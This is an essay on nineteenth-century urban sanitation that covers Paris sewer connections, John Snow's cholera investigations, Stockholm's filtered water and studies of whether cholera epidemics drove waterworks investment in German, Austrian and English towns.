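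Belgrand's design avoided London's worst mistake by using two separate networks of water pipes. One carried spring water to people's homes through closed aqueducts, and the other carried river and canal water for washing streets, watering gardens and supplying industry. The first long aqueduct, from the Dhuis, opened in 1865, and a larger one from the Vanne followed in 1874. The main sewers cut across a large loop in the Seine to take waste to Asnières, well downstream. The sewage badly polluted the river from Clichy to Mantes. In 1869 the city began large-scale trials at Gennevilliers, where it spread sewage on farmland so that the soil would filter it.

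Paris had 163 kilometres of sewers in 1854 and more than 500 by 1870, according to the French national library (BnF, 2019). However, the suburbs it annexed in 1860 had far less developed infrastructure. Residents of the old city each received 85 litres of water a day. In part of the annexed area, a private company supplied 16 to 20 litres at a much higher price. It drew this water from the Seine downstream of Paris, where it was often blackish.

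### Sewers that few toilets could use

*Sewers' diffusion and the decline of mortality* (Kesztenbaum and Rosenthal, 2016) compares the length of the sewers with the number of buildings that had a direct connection, meaning their toilets emptied straight into the sewer. The table uses its figures, except for the 1900 count, which comes from *Renseignements généraux sur les eaux et l'assainissement de Paris* (Bechmann, 1900).

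| Year | Sewer lines, as a share of the 1913 length | Buildings with a direct connection |
|---|---|---|
| 1885 | 67% | About 100 of 65,000 |
| 1895 | 85% | 10% |
| 1900 | — | About 17,000 of 80,000 |
| 1904 | — | 37,342, or about half |
| 1913 | 100% | 68% |

In 1885 the main obstacle was legal. The sewers were allowed to take only liquid waste, because engineers feared that too little water flowed through them to carry solids away. In the simplest buildings, all waste went into a pit. Others had a filtering tub that held back the solids and let the liquids run off to the sewer or the street. Contractors had to empty both the pits and the tubs.

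Before the war of 1870, the firm that turned the waste into fertiliser at Bondy, outside Paris, also paid the city about 460,000 francs a year. By 1885, two-thirds of buildings had piped water, and as people used more water, they had more dirty water to get rid of.

In 1871, Belgrand had proposed letting solids into any sewer with enough water and charging landlords 50 francs for each downpipe that emptied straight into the sewer. The money would have helped to finish the network and purify the sewage on farmland. The city did not allow direct connection until 1886, at a fee of 60 francs a year per downpipe.

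### Landlords and fees

After 1886 the obstacle was money. Landlords had to pay to convert their buildings and then pay a yearly fee, and by some accounts the two together cost twice as much as keeping a septic tank. Kesztenbaum and Rosenthal calculate that if landlords in 1895 had connected buildings at the 1913 rate per kilometre of sewer, 55 per cent of buildings would have been connected instead of 10 per cent. Building more sewers would therefore have made little difference.

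More than 80 per cent of Parisian homes were rented, so landlords decided whether to connect a building, and they did so if they expected the rent to rise by more than the cost. In 1878 the average rent was 3,200 francs a year in the Champs-Élysées neighbourhood and 179 francs in Charonne, a poor neighbourhood in the east. The fee for one downpipe was under 2 per cent of one household's rent around the Champs-Élysées and a third of it in Charonne. Landlords around the Champs-Élysées connected their buildings quickly. In Charonne, several households could share a pipe and its fee, but tenants still had little to offer a landlord in return for a connection.

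The city halved the fee for buildings that rented for less than 500 francs. This limit seems to have applied to the whole building, in which case the discount cannot have helped many people. Paris had about eleven or twelve homes per building in 1900, and three average flats in Charonne would together have rented for more than 500 francs.

The city could have connected everyone within a few years by taxing all buildings. Kesztenbaum and Rosenthal argue that this was politically impossible because Paris was so unequal that wealthy people would have had to subsidise a very large number of poor ones. The argument is plausible, and British property owners resisted local rates for much the same reason.

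In 1894 a law obliged landlords to connect their buildings. Landlords had fought this requirement in the courts and in politics, and they continued to fight it after the law passed. The authorities enforced the law selectively and in effect exempted older buildings, so Kesztenbaum and Rosenthal conclude that it was binding only on new ones. They point out that connections did not jump sharply after 1894 in the old central districts, where almost nothing new was being built.

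Their own figures suggest that the law did somewhat more than that. Roughly 30,000 buildings gained a connection between 1895 and 1904, but the total number of buildings in Paris grew by only 20 per cent between 1876 and 1911, so most of the newly connected buildings must have been old ones. Some landlords may have decided that they would have to comply eventually. Others may have copied their neighbours or responded to a new scale of charges, which by 1899 ran from 10 to 1,500 francs a year per building. Owners of expensive buildings paid more, although there were too few of them to subsidise everybody else.

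By 1913, fewer than 60 per cent of buildings in the 12th, 13th and 20th districts, on the eastern edge of Paris, were connected to the sewers. Even in 1928, the share was only 67 to 77 per cent in the least connected quarter of districts, compared with more than 85 per cent in the best connected. Kesztenbaum and Rosenthal estimate that sewer connections added several years to life expectancy, so the delay probably caused many deaths in the poorest neighbourhoods.

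### The epidemics of 1884 and 1892

Paris allowed direct connection two years after the cholera of 1884 and made it compulsory two years after the cholera of 1892. Both epidemics were small in the capital, so the timing may not mean that they caused these changes. According to the study of compulsory purchase, cholera killed 986 people in Paris in 1884 and 713 in 1892, compared with 19,615 in 1849. As a share of the population, deaths in 1884 were about one-fortieth of those in 1849.

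The plan was also older than the epidemics. Belgrand had proposed it in 1871, and the Préfecture de la Seine's *Assainissement de Paris* records that on 11 April 1884 the city council debated a draft law for a municipal charge on removing cesspool waste. Cholera did not reach Toulon until that June. The epidemics may have hurried the last steps, as cholera seems to have done in the House of Lords in 1848, but the only evidence for this is the timing. Typhoid, which had caused an epidemic in Paris in 1882, gave officials a more regular reason to act.

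Cholera had more influence in the Mediterranean ports, where the epidemic of 1884 was worst. Frioux describes how the epidemic put Toulon's sanitation on the national agenda, on the argument that one unhealthy town permanently endangered the rest of the country. From 1884, the central government had its advisory committee on public hygiene review towns' water supply plans. Marseille began its sanitation works in the 1890s.

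Toulon was much slower. In 1895, eleven years after the epidemic, about 33 people died there for every 24 born, and civilians died of typhoid at about one and a half times the national rate. A local doctor expected the works to take more than a generation. Councils everywhere hesitated to borrow millions of francs and raise taxes to pay for sewers.

Frioux also points to causes other than cholera. France lost a war to Germany in 1870–71, and smallpox killed at least 200,000 people around the same time. Reformers began to speak of avoidable deaths as a loss of national strength, an argument that did not depend on an epidemic.

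### The public health law of 1902

These concerns led to France's first general public health law, of 15 February 1902. It required spa towns and towns of more than 20,000 people to set up a health office, and it strengthened the rules on unhealthy housing. *Oswaldo Cruz and France's public health law* (Costa and Sanglard, 2006) suggests that the law may have been a model for sanitary regulations in Rio de Janeiro.

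The law was weak at home. Inspectors could hardly close bad housing when the tenants had nowhere else to live. The government could force a town to build sanitary works only through a long procedure in article 9, which began when the town's death rate had stayed above the national average for three years. Frioux knows of only one case of its use, in the small town of Privas. The law also gave no technical guidance. Jules Courmont, a hygienist in Lyon, complained that a mayor could read the whole text without learning that river water could be purified.

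Officials in Paris blamed town councils for France's slow progress. Using local archives, Frioux (2007) finds in *Villes et entreprises* that many councils were trying to improve sanitation, though some tried much harder than others. They learned from each other and from companies that sold equipment. Metropolitics' *Cities transformed by hygienism*, a review of Frioux's later book, adds that the central government often hindered them. A town's plan for water or sewers had to pass a series of expert reviews, from the local to the national level, which could be very discouraging.

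The compulsory laws of 1866 to 1875 gave the British government more power than the French government had to make a town build sewers, even though France is usually thought of as the more centralised country. The French government could rebuild Paris through a prefect it appointed, without the residents' agreement. In other towns, it could delay a council that wanted to build, because the council needed its approval to get a subsidy, but it had almost no practical way to make an unwilling council build.

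## Outbreak investigations: did clean water stop cholera?

Waterworks could protect people from cholera only if the disease spread through water, and in the early 1850s few doctors thought this was its main route. John Snow got the idea from the symptoms. Most epidemic diseases began with fever, which suggested a poison in the blood, but cholera began in the gut. Snow reasoned that patients had swallowed something that multiplied inside them and left in their diarrhoea, which got into other people's food and water. Some doctors in Bristol reached a similar conclusion in 1849 and announced that they had found a fungus that caused the disease, but others soon discredited the claim. Eyler (2001), in *The changing assessments of John Snow's and William Farr's cholera studies*, thinks this episode convinced Snow that he needed evidence from outbreaks.

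### Broad Street, 1854

On the night of 31 August 1854, cholera broke out around Broad Street in Soho, in central London. Within about ten days it had killed more than 500 people who lived or worked within a few hundred yards of each other. Snow suspected the public pump in Broad Street, but when he examined its water on 3 September he found so little dirt that he hesitated. He then asked the General Register Office, which recorded deaths, for a list of the people who had died locally that week.

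The list included 83 deaths from the first three days of the outbreak. Of these, 73 happened in the area where people normally used the Broad Street pump. Snow found that 61 of the 73 had drunk from it and six had not, and he could learn nothing about the other six. The remaining ten had lived nearer to another pump, but the families of five always sent to Broad Street because they preferred the water, and another three were children who went to school near the Broad Street pump.

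The exceptions were better evidence than the cluster of deaths. A workhouse among the affected streets had its own well, and only five of its 535 inmates died. None of the 70 or so men at the Broad Street brewery died, and the owner believed they drank only beer. But a factory that made percussion caps for guns kept two tubs of pump water for its staff of about 200, and 18 of them died. That is about 9 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent of the workhouse inmates.

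The factory owner's widowed mother had moved to Hampstead, several miles away, but still liked the Broad Street water, and a cart brought her a large bottle of it. She drank some on 31 August and died of cholera on 2 September. A visiting niece drank it too, went home to Islington and died there. Neither Hampstead nor Islington had any other cholera cases at the time. A doctor working for the General Board of Health told Snow about the widow (Paneth, Vinten-Johansen and colleagues, *A Rivalry of Foulness*, 1998).

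Snow's map marks each death with a line at the victim's house. The lines cluster around the pump and thin out where another pump was easier to reach. The map covers deaths up to 30 September, so Snow cannot have used it to persuade the parish authorities when he met them on 7 September. The parish and the Board of Health later published a more complete map. A modern reanalysis, *The mortality rates and the space-time patterns of John Snow's cholera epidemic*, splits the deaths by week and finds that they stayed concentrated around the pump even as the number fell from 271 in the worst week to 41 two weeks later.

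The parish removed the pump's handle on 8 September, when the outbreak was nearly over. New fatal attacks had peaked at 143 on 1 September and fallen to 28 on the 7th and 12 on the 8th. Of the 571 fatal attacks that Snow could date, only 43 began after the 8th. The outbreak declined partly because more than three-quarters of the residents of the worst streets had fled within six days.

Stieva (2023), in *Public Health Interventions in Historical Perspective*, uses weekly death returns to challenge the story that removing the pump handle ended the outbreak. She is right that it didn't, but Snow never claimed it had. He wrote that new cases had already fallen so far by then that nobody could tell whether the well was still infectious. If it was, closing it might have prevented some later cases.

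Snow also could not explain how the well had become infected, because a workman who opened it had seen no hole in the brickwork. A parish committee, which included Snow, found the probable answer the following spring. A five-month-old baby at 40 Broad Street had died on 2 September, and someone had rinsed its nappies over a cesspool inches from the well's decayed lining. Snow had missed the case because the death record gave the cause as diarrhoea. In *Henry Whitehead and Cholera in Broad Street*, Chave argues that later accounts have neglected the important contribution that Whitehead, a clergyman, made to the investigation.

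According to Eyler, Snow's colleagues found the Hampstead deaths suggestive, but the rest of the Broad Street evidence did not convince them. One reviewer pointed out that London had so many wells that any outbreak would probably have had one near its centre.

### Two water companies in South London

Snow's stronger study covered a much larger area. In parts of South London, two water companies had pipes in the same streets because they had once competed for customers, according to Snow's *Cholera and the Water Supply*. Neighbours in similar houses could therefore have different water. During the epidemic of 1849, both companies took sewage-contaminated water from the Thames in central London. In 1852 the Lambeth company moved its intake upriver to Thames Ditton, beyond the reach of the tide. The Southwark and Vauxhall company was still drawing water at Battersea when cholera returned.

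In the summer of 1854 Snow went to the address of every cholera death in the districts that Lambeth's pipes reached and asked which company supplied the house. Many tenants did not know, since their landlords paid the bill. Snow then took a sample of the water and added silver nitrate, which reacts with salt to form a white solid. A gallon of Southwark and Vauxhall water gave 91 grains of the solid, and a gallon of Lambeth water gave just over two, so he could tell them apart at a glance.

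The table gives Snow's results for the first seven weeks of the epidemic, up to 26 August 1854.

| Water supply | Houses | Cholera deaths | Deaths per 10,000 houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwark and Vauxhall | 40,046 | 1,263 | 315 |
| Lambeth | 26,107 | 98 | 37 |
| Rest of London | 256,423 | 1,422 | 59 |

Snow's figure of 59 for the rest of London seems to be a mistake, since his own counts give 55. Deaths per house were about 8.5 times as high with Southwark and Vauxhall water as with Lambeth water (315 divided by 37). The ratio fell from about 14 in the first four weeks to about five in the seven weeks after 26 August. Snow expected a decline, because cholera would also spread from person to person as the epidemic grew.

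He called this an experiment "on the grandest scale", and it does resemble a trial in which researchers randomly assign people to groups so that the groups differ only in their treatment. Landlords had picked a water company years earlier, when both companies supplied similar water. About 300,000 people, rich and poor, then got cleaner or dirtier water without choosing it, and mostly without knowing.

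The figures in the table are not limited to that experiment. Snow did not know how many houses each company served in the streets they shared, so he used the total each served anywhere. Many Southwark and Vauxhall houses were in places such as Bermondsey, where Lambeth had no pipes. The physician Edmund Parkes noticed this when he reviewed Snow's work, and objected that the companies' whole territories differed in height above the river, income and quality of housing, any of which might affect cholera.

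Parkes was right about the method, but Snow's detailed counts suggest that the result would have held after the correction. In the 16 sub-districts that both companies supplied, Snow found 525 deaths in houses supplied by Southwark and Vauxhall and 94 in houses supplied by Lambeth. Even if all 40,046 of Southwark and Vauxhall's houses had been in those sub-districts, which is impossible, its death rate there would have been 131 per 10,000 houses, compared with roughly 40 for Lambeth. It had fewer houses there than that, so the true ratio in the shared area must have been at least three, and was probably a good deal higher.

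Snow's study had other weaknesses. He counted deaths per house, not per person. The Registrar-General later estimated the population that each company served, but his figures give almost exactly 6.7 people per house for both, so he had probably assumed that their houses were equally full. For some districts that only Southwark and Vauxhall supplied, an assistant checked the water in the first four weeks, and Snow assumed that the proportions stayed the same for the next three. The salt test was also less reliable than he first thought. Eyler writes that the saltiness of Southwark and Vauxhall's water had varied by a factor of 20, because the tide reached the company's intake. This probably caused few errors in the dry summer of 1854, when the two supplies were very different.

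A comparison over time avoids some of these problems. In the sub-districts supplied only by the Southwark and Vauxhall company, cholera deaths rose 9 per cent, from 2,261 in 1849 to 2,458 in 1854. In those also supplied by the Lambeth company, they fell from 3,905 to 2,547. If the mixed sub-districts had followed the same trend as the others, they would have had about 4,250 deaths in 1854, about 1,700 more than they did. Permanent differences between the areas, such as height above the river, cannot explain this gap, because they were the same in both years.

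Economists now call this method "difference in differences". Coleman repeats it with modern statistics in *A Modern Statistical Re-Analysis of John Snow's 1854 South London 'Grand Experiment'* and agrees with Snow that water was the main cause. Coleman (2023) also defends Snow's later paper against criticism by Koch and Denike in *Re-Evaluating John Snow's 1856 South London Study*. Coleman argues that they used the wrong statistical test and changed some of Snow's data after misreading the historical record.

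### Why officials rejected Snow's explanation

The General Board of Health had its own committee of five eminent doctors investigate the epidemic. Their report, published in 1855, had a 352-page scientific appendix, almost a third of it on the weather. The committee dismissed Snow's account of the Broad Street pump, writing "we see no reason to adopt this belief". It had not found proof that cholera patients' waste had got into the well, or that people who drank from it had suffered more than neighbours who did not.

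Both objections were reasonable at the time, because the parish committee had not yet traced the contamination to the baby's nappies and Snow had not counted how many people drank the water and stayed well. *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* attributes the Board's refusal partly to the timing of the pump handle's removal, but the reasons the Board's committee gave were about whether the water was contaminated and who had drunk it.

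The committee's conclusion that the distribution of cholera in London depended less on water than on air is harder to defend. Its own chemist and microscopist had both ranked Lambeth's water among the cleanest and Southwark and Vauxhall's among the dirtiest. The microscopist, Arthur Hassall, saw swarms of tiny organisms called vibrios in every sample of cholera patients' diarrhoea. These were very probably the cause of cholera, but he thought the disease had merely given them a good place to grow.

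The committee did accept that foul water made cholera worse, as the previous Board had. In *Additional extracts from overview by Lord Ashley, Edwin Chadwick*, the Board's account of the epidemic of 1848–49, Ashley, Chadwick and Smith describe a well in Manchester polluted by a leaking sewer. The 30 houses that used it had 25 cholera deaths, while 60 nearby houses that used other water had no cases. The Board counted foul water among several things that "predisposed" people to the disease, along with damp, overcrowding, tiredness and plums, but still considered bad air the main one.

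Doctors also had evidence against Snow. Parkes recalled that in 1832 people had tasted and even drunk cholera patients' discharges without harm, and that the women who washed patients' clothes did not seem to suffer more than others. Snow irritated his colleagues by insisting that cholera spread only through the mouth, when most of them believed epidemics had many causes.

William Farr, the chief statistician at the General Register Office, had an explanation that seemed to fit the numbers better. He found that in 1849 cholera had killed fewer people the higher they lived above the Thames. If C is the number of deaths per 10,000 people at a height of e feet, and C′ is the number at e′ feet, Farr's law was

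C = C′ × (e′ + 12.8) / (e + 12.8).

Farr's formula predicted 99 deaths per 10,000 at 10 feet and 22 at 90 feet, and the actual figures were 102 and 22. Farr expected this pattern if poisonous vapour rose from the river and thinned out with height. But the low-lying districts with the most cholera also drew their water from the dirtiest stretch of the Thames, so height was at least partly a stand-in for water quality.

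Farr, one of the committee's five members, still took Snow seriously. Dean (2016) points out that Farr had called Snow's theory "in many respects the most important". He gave Snow unpublished death records and had local registrars record the water supply of houses where people died. Eyler considers Farr the more open-minded of the two. Paneth and colleagues prefer Snow's narrower approach, because evidence could have disproved his theory. If the brewery workers had drunk from the pump and stayed healthy, that would have counted against it. The Board's theory allowed for so many causes that hardly any observation could contradict it.

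### East London, 1866

Snow died in 1858. When cholera returned in 1866, Farr noticed early on that deaths were unusually high in the area supplied by the East London Waterworks Company. He published the figures and pressed for an investigation. Official inquiries found that the company had been illegally pumping from an old reservoir at Old Ford. Sewage from West Ham's new sewers had contaminated the reservoir. *Simulating long-term impacts of mortality shocks* (2021) puts the deaths in a single week at 908.

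The outbreak followed the boundaries of the company's supply area and was worst among people who got water from Old Ford. It also ended unusually fast, which Farr attributed to changes the company made once the deaths became public. This is better evidence for the effect of stopping the supply than the removal of the Broad Street pump handle, although the outbreak may already have been fading when the company acted. Stieva notes that more patients died in hospitals and other institutions in 1866 than in earlier epidemics, which makes it harder to map where they caught the disease.

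Farr now accepted most of Snow's theory. He still thought that cholera could spread through personal contact, air and sewer vapour, but estimated that these together had caused no more than five deaths per 10,000 people in London. He also kept his law of elevation. Recent research on microbes, including Louis Pasteur's work on fermentation, had made it easier to believe that something alive in the water caused the disease.

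Other officials were slower to change their minds. The Medical Officer tried to clear the company, and *Final catastrophe* says the company's defence matched mainstream medical opinion at the time, which London's medical officers of health shared. By 1868, however, *The Lancet* was crediting Farr with making the case that water spread cholera "irresistible". London's water was also now checked monthly.

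### Filtered water in Stockholm

Snow had some evidence on filtering water, as distinct from moving an intake upriver. The Chelsea company took its water from the Thames opposite Southwark and Vauxhall's intake, but stored and filtered it, and its districts had about half the death rate. However, Millbank Prison also filtered Thames water, through sand and charcoal, and its inmates suffered badly. Snow suspected that storage had done more good than filtering.

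*The effect of water filtration on cholera mortality* (Knutsson, 2025) tests this with much better records from Stockholm's last severe cholera outbreak, in 1866. The city had opened a sand filtration plant in 1861, modelled on British ones, and by June 1866 about 26 per cent of houses had a contract for piped, filtered water. Knutsson matched the contracts to a census of 3,208 addresses and to parish death records, then compared monthly deaths in houses with and without the filtered water.

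The study uses a fixed-effects panel design, which follows the same places over time and removes their permanent differences and any change common to all of them. If a house always had high mortality because its tenants were poor, or a hard winter raised deaths everywhere, the result would not change.

In the month before the outbreak, houses with and without filtered water had almost identical death rates, at about 263 per 100,000 people. During the first two months of cholera, the rate was nearly twice as high in houses without filtered water. After three months, there had been 330 fewer deaths per 100,000 people in houses with filtered water, and the gap later peaked at about 400. The gap did not close quickly after the outbreak, which suggests that cholera had mostly killed people who would otherwise have lived at least several months longer.

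To check whether landlords who paid for water simply had healthier tenants, Knutsson repeated the analysis for the same months in 1861–1864, when there was no cholera outbreak, and found no significant difference between the two groups of houses. Wealth or better housing would probably have protected people from other diseases too, so this is fairly strong evidence that the water explains the difference during the outbreak.

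The records do not give causes of death, and many deaths have no usable address. Knutsson also leaves out prisons, poorhouses and other institutions, so the poorest people are probably under-represented. Neighbours could have shared a tap, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. The study also cannot separate the effect of filtration from that of piped water, since households with a contract got both. Knutsson's suggestion that filtration could almost completely remove the risk of dying from cholera is plausible, but the missing deaths make it hard to be sure.

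### The right remedy under the wrong theory

Few people in Stockholm knew why the filtered water worked. In 1866 the city's doctors handed out a pamphlet on avoiding cholera. It advised people to drink less liquor, keep their feet warm and open their windows, but did not mention drinking water. Most doctors there believed in miasma, and one argument for piped water was that it could be used to wash the streets.

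British officials had also acted correctly for the wrong reason. During the epidemic of 1848–49, a surgeon in Lambeth found that the pump water in one court stank of a cesspool. Someone removed the pump's piston, and the court had no more cases. John Sutherland, the Board of Health's chief inspector, wrote after the 1854 epidemic that the dispute over how foul water caused cholera was "of no great practical value", because everyone agreed that foul water was dangerous.

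That gives the miasma theory too much credit. It also led officials to spread lime on the streets around Broad Street, which cost a lot and can't have done much good, and it gave them no reason to isolate patients. The Broad Street pump's water looked cleaner than that of other pumps in the parish, so someone judging by dirt or smell would have left the pump open. Davenport and colleagues think that London's water rules of 1852 probably prevented major outbreaks after the 1850s, except when a water company broke them. But Parliament passed those rules before Snow compared the two companies, and inspectors could not have used the theory behind them to work out which breaches would kill people.

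Evidence that clean water prevented cholera deaths does not show why councils paid for it. Stockholm's council wanted healthier residents, but it also wanted pressurized water for factories and firefighting, and it put off a large sewer system until 1875 because of the cost. Fear of cholera may have made councils spend more, but comparing deaths in houses with and without a tap does not show whether it did.

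## Comparisons between cities: did cholera cause investment?

If fear of cholera made councils spend money on water, towns that lost many people to it should have built waterworks sooner than similar towns that escaped. Comparing towns gives better evidence than comparing dates, because towns in the same country had much the same laws and newspapers, but only some had a severe epidemic. The clearest such test comes from Germany rather than Britain or France.

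Towns similar enough to compare are hard to find. Large, prosperous trading towns had cholera outbreaks more often and could also afford pipes, so they might have built early even without an epidemic. Differences in size could also hide a real effect of cholera on investment. Kappner (2025), in *The Mortality Impact of Cholera in Germany*, counted cholera deaths in 2,685 German cities and found the highest death rates in towns of roughly 1,000 to 3,000 people, especially in the earlier epidemics. Such small towns usually built waterworks late because they had few customers to share the cost of a pumping station.

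### The German epidemic of 1866

Cholera killed 114,519 people in Prussia, the largest German state, in 1866. *Epidemics and urban growth* (Gallardo-Albarrán and Kappner, 2025) puts that year's crude death rate at 35.7 per 1,000, the highest of the century. Most German towns still relied on wells and rivers. *The global sanitary revolution in historical perspective* (Gallardo-Albarrán, 2024) reports that even in 1870 only 13 per cent of the larger ones had modern waterworks. An epidemic could therefore have led many towns to invest in waterworks.

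*Private Interest in the Public Good*, a working paper by Gallardo-Albarrán and Kappner (2026), tests whether cholera led cities to invest in waterworks. It compares the severity of the 1866 epidemic with the later construction of waterworks in more than 2,500 cities. In cities without cholera, the chance that waterworks would open in any given year was about 1.1 per cent. The epidemic raised this by 0.4 percentage points to about 1.5 per cent, a relative increase of about 35 per cent.

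The table shows what those chances would mean if they stayed the same every year and no city had waterworks at the start.

| | Cities without cholera in 1866 | Cities with cholera in 1866 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of opening waterworks in a year | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Openings per 1,000 cities in the first year | 11 | 15 |
| Share with waterworks after 20 years | 20% | 26% |
| Share with waterworks after 45 years | 39% | 49% |

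Of the 15 waterworks that opened in the first year, 11 would have opened without the epidemic. Cholera therefore had an effect, but it accounts for only about a quarter of the new waterworks, even in the places it hit.

In reality, building sped up after 1870, but the gap of 10 percentage points after 45 years is close to the actual gap of 11 points in 1911. The epidemic therefore seems to have done more than bring some projects forward by a few years. However, 92 per cent of cities with more than 15,000 people had waterworks by 1900, so in most of those cholera can only have changed when the waterworks were built. The lasting difference must come mainly from smaller towns.

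### Troop movements as a source of chance

Cholera and waterworks could still be linked only because the same towns were prone to both. Gallardo-Albarrán and Kappner therefore use the war between Austria and Prussia in the summer of 1866, when soldiers carried cholera across the country. The army chose its routes for military reasons, presumably without regard to which councils were considering waterworks, so some towns had worse epidemics partly by chance.

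The paper used an epidemiological model of how troop movements spread cholera to estimate how many of each city's cholera deaths came from the army. It then tested whether cities with more of these deaths were more likely to build waterworks, and the result supported its main finding. This method, which economists call instrumental variables, works only if the army's routes affected the building of waterworks solely by spreading cholera.

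That assumption is plausible but not certain. Armies in 1866 relied heavily on railways, and a town on a main line was probably also growing and attracting industry. That would have given it other reasons to build. The war may have affected town budgets too. Even so, the troop movements make the result much more convincing than a simple comparison of badly and lightly hit towns. Kappner and Gallardo-Albarrán point out that 1866 was unusual, because war did not determine where Prussia's other cholera epidemics spread. The same method would not work for those epidemics.

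### Employers and skilled workers

The authors think self-interest explains the effect. About two-thirds of those who died in cholera epidemics were of working age, and skilled workers were also at risk. Industrialists could lose a lot when skilled workers died, because expensive machines earned little without people who could run them. Landowners would lose less because their labourers needed less training.

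The pattern across cities fits this. Places where merchants and industrialists held power were more likely to build waterworks after the epidemic, while places with agricultural elites built few, even where cholera had been severe. Some industries needed a lot of water themselves, but accounting for that did not change the result.

Krieger (2022), in *Elites and Health Infrastructure Improvements in Industrializing Regimes*, reaches a compatible conclusion using data on more than 5,000 Prussian politicians. Krieger finds that elites improved access to health services because workers' movements pressured them, but voluntarily adopted policies to prevent outbreaks.

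The labour shortage does not seem to have lasted long. Gallardo-Albarrán and Kappner follow almost 1,000 Prussian cities and find that one extra percentage point of cholera mortality reduced a city's population growth by about 0.5 per cent right after an epidemic. After the epidemics of 1865–74, growth returned to normal within about three years. If employers could replace dead workers that quickly, it is less obvious why they would pay for waterworks to protect the replacements. However, population figures do not distinguish a trained mechanic from a farm labourer who has just moved to town, so a shortage of skills could have lasted longer.

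Fear for their own lives might also explain why industrialists acted and landowners did not. In 1866, cholera death rates in German cities were about 15 times those in the surrounding countryside, according to Kappner. Factory owners and merchants were more likely than landowners to live in town, where they and their families were at risk. The two motives are hard to tell apart because both would lead the same people to support waterworks.

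### Cities that responded slowly or for other reasons

An earlier and simpler comparison found no clear pattern. In *Water, Politics, and Disease*, Gallardo-Albarrán (2024) compared the rise in deaths between 1865 and 1866 in 77 Prussian cities with the year each city completed its waterworks. Some cities where deaths had risen by more than 75 per cent built their waterworks within a few years, but so did cities with much smaller rises. Other badly hit cities waited until the 1890s.

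This is consistent with the 2026 result. Even if cholera had hit all 77 cities, an extra 0.4 percentage points a year would add only about three waterworks in a decade, which would be hard to notice on a graph. The earlier comparison also did not adjust for cities' size or wealth. But the wide scatter shows that cholera poorly predicted when a particular city would build.

Cholera killed almost 19,000 people in Berlin between 1831 and 1873, but the city did not get modern waterworks until 1856, a quarter of a century after its first epidemic. Kappner (2020), in *“Cholera Forcing” and the Urban Water Infrastructure*, finds that concern for the city's appearance mattered more than concern for health in getting the waterworks onto the agenda. The council did not want to pay, so an agency of the Prussian state signed a contract with a private consortium. Ten years later, only 40 per cent of building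 lots were connected.

The waterworks may even have made cholera worse. They brought far more water into a city that had no safe way to dispose of it, and in 1866 the disease returned in a severe epidemic. Berlin took roughly another 25 years to deal with its sewers. Doctors and planners agreed that the city needed cleaning up, but not on how. Some wanted sewers, and others wanted carts to take the waste away in containers. They argued over whether the river or the soil purified sewage better, and some feared that sewers would carry poisonous gas from house to house. Miasma theory was vague enough to support any of these positions, and decades of careful statistics on cholera did not settle the dispute.

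Kappner therefore disputes "cholera forcing", the historian Christopher Hamlin's term for the belief that epidemics compelled cities to build clean water systems. In the 2019 working paper of the same title, Kappner argues that cholera was a weak motive, and also an ambiguous one because it sometimes inspired harmful measures. Kappner also suggests that Berlin's experience was the norm in Europe, since the city was a political and scientific centre. This is not very convincing, because capitals are often unusual and most German towns did not have a state agency that bypassed the council to arrange their water supply.

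The Berlin study and the 2026 paper, which share Kappner as an author, do not really conflict. Berlin opened its waterworks ten years before the 1866 epidemic, so it could not be one of the cities that opened them in response. The two studies also address different questions, since an epidemic can make cities more likely to build something without making them build the right thing or build in the right order.

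Linz, in Austria, took even longer. Cholera killed about 430 people there in 1855, in a city that had only 31,000 residents in 1869. According to Pichler-Baumgartner (2017), *The Overrated Effect of Cholera and Typhoid Fever on Sanitary Reform*, more than ten years passed before the council discussed a modern water system. When cholera returned in 1873, the council calmed the residents and disinfected the cesspools. A private water project failed that year, and two more failed later in the decade. In 1883 a Danube flood led to 26 typhoid deaths, and doctors and the army pressed the council to act. The council agreed that the matter was urgent, despite strong resistance from house owners, but the municipal waterworks did not open until 1893.

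Pichler-Baumgartner concludes that cholera and typhoid did not trigger reform in Linz but kept reminding people of the need for it. That seems a fair description, although one city cannot show how common this was. The Linz case also suggests that a test based on a single epidemic could miss some of cholera's influence, if repeated outbreaks gradually weakened opposition everywhere.

Hamburg built lasting waterworks, the first modern ones in Germany, because of a fire rather than cholera. After much of the city burned down in 1842, officials wanted hydrants, and William Lindley, the English engineer in charge of rebuilding, persuaded them to follow Chadwick's ideas on water and sewers. Hamburg finished the works in 1849, according to Gallardo-Albarrán.

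The city also had plans from 1852 to filter its water, but failed to carry them out for forty years. Its merchants feared quarantines, so they preferred miasma theory. In 1892, the waterworks spread cholera through the city in unfiltered river water, while neighbouring cities that filtered their water had only a few cases.

### Borrowing costs in England

In England and Wales, much of the spending on sanitation came long after the last cholera epidemic. *Interest Rates, Sanitation Infrastructure, and Mortality Decline in Nineteenth-Century England and Wales* (Chapman, 2022) uses the yearly accounts of more than 800 town councils outside London. Borrowing rose after the Public Health Act of 1875, then slumped in the 1880s. By 1885 only 40 per cent of the towns had loans for water supply and 64 per cent had loans for sewers. Many of the towns without water loans were small or bought their water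 from private companies, so a town without a loan could still have piped water.

Towns' investment rose sharply after 1890. They borrowed £4 million in 1887 and £18 million in 1903, and invested more between 1890 and 1903 than in the previous 15 years. Cholera may have contributed indirectly, through the laws of 1866–75 that required towns to act, but those laws had been in force for at least 15 years by then.

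Chapman argues that cheaper credit was an important cause. The average interest rate that councils paid fell from 4.0 to 3.4 per cent, which would save a town £600 a year on a loan of £100,000. Chapman's first test, a fixed-effects panel study like the one on Stockholm's filtered water, compares changes in interest rates and investment within each town. The fall in rates would account for about a quarter of the growth in the typical town's stock of sanitary works. A general scare, such as alarm at the news from Hamburg in 1892, could not produce this result, because it would have affected every town at once.

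Towns that wanted to build might have looked harder for cheap loans, so Chapman also uses an instrumental variable based on councils' borrowing before 1887 from the Public Works Loan Board, a government lender. Councils that had borrowed heavily from the Board found it harder to benefit when market rates fell. Private lenders worried that the government would be repaid first if the town ran into financial trouble, and from 1895 the Treasury charged councils extra for repaying early.

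By this method, falling interest rates explain about 40 per cent of the typical town's investment between 1887 and 1903. The towns that had used the Board could have differed from the others in other ways, but Chapman allows for their size, tax base and earlier debts. Interest rates were also unrelated to towns' everyday spending on sanitation, which suggests that the rates did not just reflect how much a council cared about sanitation.

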